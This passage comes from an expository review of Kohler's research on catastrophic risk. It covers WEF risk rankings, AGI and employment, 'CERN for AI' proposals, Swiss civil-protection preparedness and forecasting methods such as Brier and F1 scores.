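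Measures can also be compared by how much they reduce the expected loss. In an invented example, an eruption and an AI catastrophe each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would kill a million people, so each has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Food reserves that prevent 30% of the eruption deaths would save an expected 300 lives a year. Emergency plans that cut the AI toll by 30%, combined with a testing rule that halves the probability, would lower the expected toll to 350 and save 650. The two hazards share a cell in the matrix, but the measures against the AI catastrophe save more than twice as many lives. The estimate of 650 is less certain, however, because developers can evade a testing rule.

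AI is also awkward to include in such a list because it has so many uses. People can use it in cyberattacks, weapons and biological research, so it changes the likelihood of hazards that already have their own entries. A government that counts an AI-assisted cyberattack under both AI and cyberattacks counts the same damage twice, but one that treats AI only as an influence on other hazards will miss the possibility that people lose control of AI systems.

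### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranks AI and natural hazards in the same list. Kohler was on the three-person core team for the 2024 edition. In its survey of nearly 1,500 people, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th for the next two years and 6th for the next ten.

Respondents rated how severe they expected the impact of each risk to be, from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by the results, so neither position is a probability. Somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely but terrible might choose the same number as somebody who thinks moderate harm almost certain. The ranks also don't show how far apart the scores were, so two risks many places apart could have similar averages. The survey took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the answers reflect what people worried about at that time.

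The jump between the two horizons still suggests that respondents saw AI as a growing danger, which can reasonably rank low over two years and high over ten. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster starts at 0.01% and doubles every year. The chance of at least one is then 0.03% over two years and about 10% over ten. A Tambora-sized eruption, whose yearly chance stays constant, has a 0.3% chance over two years and 1.6% over ten, so it is more likely than the AI disaster over the shorter period but less likely over the longer one. The AI figures here are invented, and real ones can't be worked out from the survey.

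In its chapter "AI in charge", the Forum considered the risks of AI over a ten-year period. It warned that concentrated markets and national-security interests could limit the safeguards on AI, and that military uses could lead to escalation. The first warning resembles the premise about competition in Kohler's 2021 report, but the text was produced jointly, and readers cannot tell from it who contributed what.

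Kohler had left the Forum by the 2026 edition, in which adverse outcomes of AI still ranked much lower over two years (30th) than over ten (5th). Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons, ranked first over two years, and extreme weather ranked first over ten. A change of one place since 2024 is weak evidence about the danger, because different people answered and the list of risks had changed.

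### AGI and the long-run future

Kohler gives his own view of AGI in *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, an essay that draws on research from 2024. The essay is about work and does not predict catastrophe. Past automation destroyed old jobs, but people moved into new ones. Kohler thinks this pattern will end if AGI surpasses people in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier knowledge. AGI would then learn each new task faster than people could, and new tasks would be automated as soon as they appeared.

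Kohler builds on a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which automation moves from the computationally simplest human tasks to the most complex. Wages for the remaining tasks rise at first. If complexity has an upper limit, automation eventually reaches every task, and labour's share of income collapses. Kohler objects that complexity is the wrong test. Some tasks, such as forecasting an economy, have no upper limit of complexity, but people do them imperfectly too. In late 2022, 85% of economists in one poll predicted an American recession for 2023 that did not happen. AI only needs to offer better value for money than people do at such work.

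People can still earn something when machines are better at everything, as some economists would point out, by specialising where their disadvantage is smallest, but their wages may be too low to live on. Kohler cites the physicist Max Tegmark's example of American horses, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them.

Kohler's essay is weaker where it relies on the exponential growth of artificial neural networks, which he contrasts with the fairly fixed capacity of the brain. In his 2021 report, he had warned that no exponential growth in nature continues for ever, citing a 1960 extrapolation in which the human population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. But AI does not need infinite growth to overtake a brain, so the warning is more relevant to when that might happen than to whether it can. Kohler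 gives no date. He described the models of the time as weak at unfamiliar problems, and models have improved greatly since. Because earlier alarms about automation proved premature, he recommends strategies that hold up "across scenarios and timelines".

In a comment below the essay, Kohler agrees that some jobs will survive because customers want a human to do them, but doubts that everyone can move into them. He links there to a Machinocene post whose theme matches *Why Swiss watches and Taylor Swift are AGI-proof*, which develops the same point. People pay millions for mechanical watches that keep worse time than a $10 quartz watch, and they watch human chess players who would lose to a computer. But such goods depend on scarcity, and personal luxury goods, a broader category, made up roughly 0.3% of the world economy in 2023. Roger Dearnaley, whose list of automation-proof work the essay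 builds on, replied to Kohler that AI systems designed to serve human values might need a constant supply of information about those values, which anyone could provide. Dearnaley was very unsure whether that demand would grow or vanish.

Mass unemployment would not in itself be a global catastrophe, since a rich society could support people who do not work. It could contribute to an existential catastrophe if people whose labour nobody needed also permanently lost political power. Kohler does not draw that conclusion in the essay, and his wage forecast is not evidence that he expects it.

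### A CERN for AI

Kohler's newsletter also includes *CERN for AI*, an overview of a proposed institution. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund jointly, and the overview opens with a scientist who envies its thousands of researchers and billions of dollars. People who want a CERN for AI have different institutions in mind. In *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a 2023 course project, Wright complained that some proposals were vague and didn't make clear whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

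European proposals for a "CERN for AI" are largely about capacity. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has promoted the idea since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a laboratory that builds trustworthy AI. Its *Building CERN for AI* presents this partly as a remedy for Europe's scattered investment in technology. Chatham House, a London institute, describes a proposal for an international coalition to research safer AI.

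Other versions would change who builds the most advanced systems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sketches an organisation that would develop AI for global, civilian purposes and over time become the leading developer. *We can prevent AI disaster* goes further and proposes a single secure facility, MAGIC, that would do the high-risk research and share breakthroughs only after proving them safe. A worldwide moratorium would stop everyone else from building AI with more than a set amount of computing power.

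Kohler's 2021 premises help distinguish these plans. One group of states could build a European laboratory without permission from others, but if it worked on the most advanced systems, it would add another capable developer to the race. MAGIC would cut the number of developers to one, but this would require restraint from every country with enough chips. The plans that are easiest to set up therefore do the least to reduce competition.

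*A CERN for AI is a distraction* similarly objects that the versions of a CERN for AI that would greatly improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic, and that the main shortage is of enforcement and political will, not research. It recommends an international treaty with red lines first, then an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

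Brundage expects such scepticism and replies that people will naturally doubt so large a change while nobody has worked out a detailed proposal. A detailed plan might also be useful if an accident suddenly made governments willing to act. But a plan cannot make them willing, and even *We can prevent AI disaster*, which argues for MAGIC, concedes that the missing part is agreement from the major countries and companies. An inspection agency would need agreement from many of the same governments, although red lines would require them to give up less than merging their leading AI companies would.

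## Resilience, preparedness and foresight in Switzerland

Some protections against catastrophe need no worldwide agreement. In chapter 2 of his 2021 report, Kohler argues that states can rarely suppress a useful technology everywhere. He then writes that it is sometimes easier to reduce risk through global public goods that one state or group of states can supply. A global public good benefits people everywhere, whoever pays for it.

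### What one state can supply alone

Kohler takes the idea from the economist Scott Barrett, who sorts global public goods by how many states have to contribute. Some need only one good effort. If one country's astronomers track an asteroid and publish its orbit, every country is warned. Others depend on all states showing restraint, or on whichever state does least. Smallpox, for example, could have returned from the last country where it circulated, however well the others had vaccinated.

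Kohler's example of a good that needs only one effort is factory capacity for mRNA vaccines that is kept running at all times. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a pathogen, so a factory can switch to a new disease by changing the instructions. One rich state could pay for this capacity, whereas closing wet markets worldwide or checking laboratory safety more strictly requires action in many states.

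Suppose, for illustration, that 20 countries could afford such a factory and each independently has a 10% chance of building one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If a safety rule works only when all 20 countries comply, and each has a 90% chance of complying, its chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Because one country is enough to develop a technology, dangerous technologies are hard to hold back, but protective ones are also likely to appear. However, the countries may not act independently, since each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

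The contrast is less sharp for wet markets than for smallpox. Closing half of the world's riskiest markets would still remove a good part of the danger. The factory also does nothing to prevent an outbreak or to help people in the weeks before a vaccine is ready, and other countries benefit only if its owner shares the doses. In a severe pandemic, voters would press their government to serve them first, so countries might have to agree on sharing before the outbreak. Kohler claims only that the factory takes less coordination. In his conclusion he also calls for stronger international funding, verification and foresight, so he does not treat national efforts as a substitute for international ones.

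He does not extend the argument to AI. Switzerland could do some things alone, such as publish tests that any regulator could use to check AI systems for dangerous abilities. But a test protects people only if developers run it and act on the result, and whether they do depends on the states where they work.

Switzerland can also make itself more resilient. It already requires importers of vital goods to hold stocks, which would help after an AI-assisted cyberattack on ports or payment systems just as they would after a storm. These stocks mainly protect the Swiss, so they are not a global public good.

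Resilience of this kind depends on the shock ending and people then rebuilding. Stockpiles are meant to last until recovery, and there would be no recovery if AI systems took lasting control from people. An adversary that studies the defences and looks for a way around them is also harder to prepare for than a storm. Protection against such outcomes depends almost entirely on prevention, where a small state has least influence.

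### What households have ready

In most disasters, people have to manage the first days largely by themselves. In *Measuring Individual Disaster Preparedness*, Kohler, Hauri and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to measure how well people could do so. The Federal Office for Civil Protection commissioned the report.

They divide preparedness into material and cognitive indicators. The material ones include emergency supplies, cash, insurance, vaccinations, smoke detectors and access to a car. The cognitive ones are knowledge of local hazards, a family emergency plan, knowing what to do in a particular disaster, and skills such as first aid. Most research counts only the emergency kit. They consider this too narrow. In a Finnish preparedness test, by comparison, seven of 15 questions are about skills.

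Swiss authorities recommend food for seven days and nine litres of water per person, enough for three to four days. After that, local authorities have a legal duty to supply drinking water. Germany recommends 20 litres and food for ten days. The surveys that Kohler and colleagues collected disagree about how many Swiss households comply. In one, 59% of respondents had water for three days, while in another only 31% of households had nine litres per person. The second survey also compared places:

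| Average supply per person, in days | City centres | Surrounding areas | Rural communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 14.6 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Food that needs no electricity | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Drinking water | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The average city household has two weeks' worth of usable food, but less than one week's worth if the power fails. When asked why they kept extra supplies, 64% of respondents said they wanted to shop less often and 37% mentioned discounts, but only 15% mentioned a supply crisis.

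Knowledge of what to do also varied by hazard. Maduz and colleagues surveyed 758 people and found that 96% knew both of two recommended actions for a pandemic and 81% knew both for an earthquake, but only 36% did for a blackout. Only 12% had an emergency plan. Insurance also has a large gap. A pool run for 17 cantons makes up to 2 billion francs available after an earthquake, which is at most 4% of the estimated 50 to 100 billion in damage from a repeat of the one that destroyed Basel in 1356.

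Kohler and colleagues found little evidence on whether emergency kits work. Few studies compare how people with and without a kit fare in a disaster, and a review of 71 official checklists found large differences in what they contain. All 71 included water, but fewer than half included a first aid kit. Some items have indirect support. After Hurricane Katrina, about 24% of emergency visits in the New Orleans area were for chronic conditions, and getting medication was one of the biggest medical problems, which is a good reason to store prescription drugs. Kohler and colleagues still think governments should promote kits while researchers gather better evidence. That seems reasonable for something as cheap as a few bottles of water, but the lack of evidence makes the number of kits a doubtful measure of how safe a country is.

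Buying supplies before a crisis also helps other people, because it doesn't add to shortages during one. In the first phase of COVID-19, a Swiss shopping-list app recorded a 2,485% rise in demand for disinfectant. Each purchase may have made sense to the buyer, but together such purchases can empty the shelves and leave hospital staff without masks.

*Individuelle Katastrophenvorsorge* (Aebi and Kamberaj, 2026), a newer study in which Kohler was not involved, reports on a survey of 924 people in autumn 2025. More respondents had food and water than in earlier surveys, but other precautions remained less common, and more than half did not know where their nearest official emergency meeting point was. Only a small share thought they were adequately prepared, yet more than half believed they could look after themselves for several days, evacuate without help and support others. People can expect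 to cope without having done what the authorities advise, but nobody has tested whether these respondents would.

About 72% of respondents felt at risk from a cyberattack, the highest share for any of the 20 hazards listed, and over 60% of them felt poorly informed about it. Only 27% felt at risk from an earthquake, although earthquakes are among the country's ten greatest risks in the national risk analysis. Personal experience may partly explain this, since 73% said an epidemic had affected them personally, while hardly anyone in Switzerland has lived through a destructive earthquake. Experience can also mislead people. Kohler and colleagues cite people who refused to evacuate because two earlier floods had reached only their driveways.

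The 2025 survey's list of hazards did not include large volcanic eruptions, or AI as a separate hazard. Seven days of food would help little if an eruption ruined harvests on several continents, because the shortage could last a year or more. Households can store enough food for a short interruption in supply, but only governments and large importers can store enough for a failed harvest.

### Scanning, forecasting and scenarios

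Governments also have to decide which disasters to prepare for. Chapters 4 to 9 of Kohler's 2021 report cover methods for this. His advice there, which is for organisations in general, is to choose a method that suits the purpose.

Horizon scanning is a regular search for weak signals, the early signs of a development that is not yet a trend. Analysts can count scientific papers, follow patents and investments, or watch groups outside the mainstream. Papers and patents miss much military research because it often goes unpublished. Kohler advises collecting what others have already found before starting a new scan, which is also his remedy for unknown knowns. Scanning can also create risks. An American programme called PREDICT took over 100,000 samples from animals and found nearly 1,000 new viruses. Kohler supports such work only under strict biosafety rules, since a sample could escape from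 a laboratory.

One advantage of forecasts is that people can check them afterwards. In 1988, Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the collapse, they remembered giving a probability that was, on average, 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given. Kohler therefore wants forecasters to write their predictions down. The wording of a question also affects the forecast. In one survey, AI researchers expected machines to match people at all tasks well before matching them at AI research, even though AI research is one of those tasks.

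The Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, can mislead when events are rare. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Kohler imagines 20,000 mutations of a virus, four of them dangerous. Virologist A declares every mutation harmless, while virologist B flags 20, including all four dangerous ones. A makes four errors and scores 0.0002. B makes 16 errors and gets a worse score, 0.0008, even though only B's forecast is useful.

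Kohler therefore suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of warnings that were right) with recall (the share of dangerous cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scores 0. B has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, and so scores 0.33. However, part of the problem is that both virologists answered only yes or no. If B had given each of the 20 flagged mutations a 20% chance of being dangerous, B's Brier score would have been 0.00016, better than A's. Asking for probabilities would have solved the problem in this case. But the gap between the two Brier scores is tiny, and for a catastrophe that happens once in centuries, no score can distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones in time.

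Kohler concludes that forecasting particular events five or more years ahead is not feasible, though analysts can still study slower structural changes. In 2021 he wrote that machine learning works best with plentiful, stable data and clear goals, which geopolitical questions lack, but he also advised readers to reassess its usefulness regularly. Forecasting tournaments are one way to do this, because organisers can give people and AI systems the same questions and score them in the same way.

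If AI systems forecast well enough, a civil protection office could use them to track hundreds of indicators and update the figures daily, which would be expensive with human experts. But even a strong result in a forecasting tournament would not show that people or machines can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster with few precedents, because tournament questions mostly cover events in the next year or two.

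Scenarios are useful when probabilities cannot be estimated. Kohler describes a method from the oil company Shell in which participants choose two important uncertainties and combine the extremes of each into four possible futures. They then check which existing plans would work in all four. Role play adds opponents and colleagues who make their own decisions. In the 1983 American war game Proud Prophet, the fictional conflict ended with about a billion deaths. Kohler writes that this may have contributed to milder nuclear rhetoric from the Reagan administration, though nobody can verify that it did.

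### Secrecy and rare attacks

Kohler's conclusions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are closer to his Swiss clients' work, although his centre planned a separate report tailored to Swiss needs. He warns against inferring a trend from the damage over a year or even a decade, since a few extreme events are likely to cause most of the harm. A country without a serious laboratory accident in 30 years may just have been lucky. He would track causes instead, such as the price of new tools, the number of people with access to dangerous materials, near misses, and the capacity to respond. Forecasters can also practise on these indicators because they get regular feedback.

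Imagining new attacks can help an attacker. Kohler uses Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He therefore recommends discussing these threats in invitation-only workshops, with confidentiality agreements where necessary. Red teams, which play the attacker to find weaknesses, should report what they find to those who can fix it before anyone publishes it.

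This advice is in tension with Boyd and Wilson's wish for public debate about the assumptions behind national risk assessments. The two are compatible if governments open the consequences of an attack to debate, but not the means. Citizens can discuss how many deaths an engineered pandemic might cause and how much to spend on vaccines without learning how to make the pathogen. The probability of an attack is harder to debate openly, because a convincing estimate may depend on how easy the attack is and which safeguards are weak.

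### Foresight inside government

Kohler compares how governments organise this work. Singapore has a foresight centre within the strategy group of the prime minister's office. In Britain, a government science office advises the prime minister, and senior officials meet regularly to discuss long-term issues. The British government's internal forecasting platform had 1,300 participants from 41 departments and several allied countries. On the platform, a junior analyst can challenge an ambassador's prediction under a pseudonym. Kohler thinks results reach top decision-makers more directly in these two countries than in Germany or Switzerland, where the work is spread across departments and outside institutes.

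The Swiss Federal Chancellery used to write government-wide outlook reports covering the next 10 to 15 years, but replaced them with invited essays on political priorities. Most other forward-looking studies come from individual departments. For example, the defence procurement agency scans for new technology, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection assesses disasters. This division keeps foresight close to people who know the subject, but it may leave no department clearly responsible for a risk that crosses departments, such as AI.

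Kohler and his colleagues give their most direct advice to Switzerland in a 2020 trend analysis. According to PreventionWeb's summary, *Trend analysis civil protection 2030*, the analysis covers twelve trends and recommends treating new technologies as opportunities, improving cooperation between the organisations involved, putting more emphasis on resilience against previously unknown threats, and taking a joint approach that keeps public trust. The first recommendation treats AI as a tool, and Kohler's 2021 report includes examples, such as services that combine machine learning with expert judgement to find and map news of infectious diseases. An office that relies on such tools also needs a way to work without them, because a disaster can cut off power and data connections.

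Kamberaj, Aebi and colleagues published a successor to the trend analysis, *Trend Analysis Civil Protection 2035 Uncertainties, Challenges and Opportunities*, in 2024, as part of an initiative by the civil protection office to strengthen its horizon scanning. This matches what Kohler recommended, but the trend reports began in 2014, before he joined the centre, so the new one is not evidence of his influence.

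Kohler's work for the think tank foraus is also about Switzerland. His profile there lists a reality check of the country's digital foreign policy ambitions and *Looking Ahead—26 Global Trends and Switzerland*. Neither has catastrophic risk as its stated subject.

Foresight can identify problems correctly and still change little. Swiss authorities rehearsed a pandemic in national exercises in 2005 and 2014, yet known weaknesses remained when COVID-19 arrived. Kohler advises organisations to settle which decisions a foresight project should inform and how. For a crisis exercise, that could mean making an official responsible for fixing each weakness it reveals, with a deadline and a budget.
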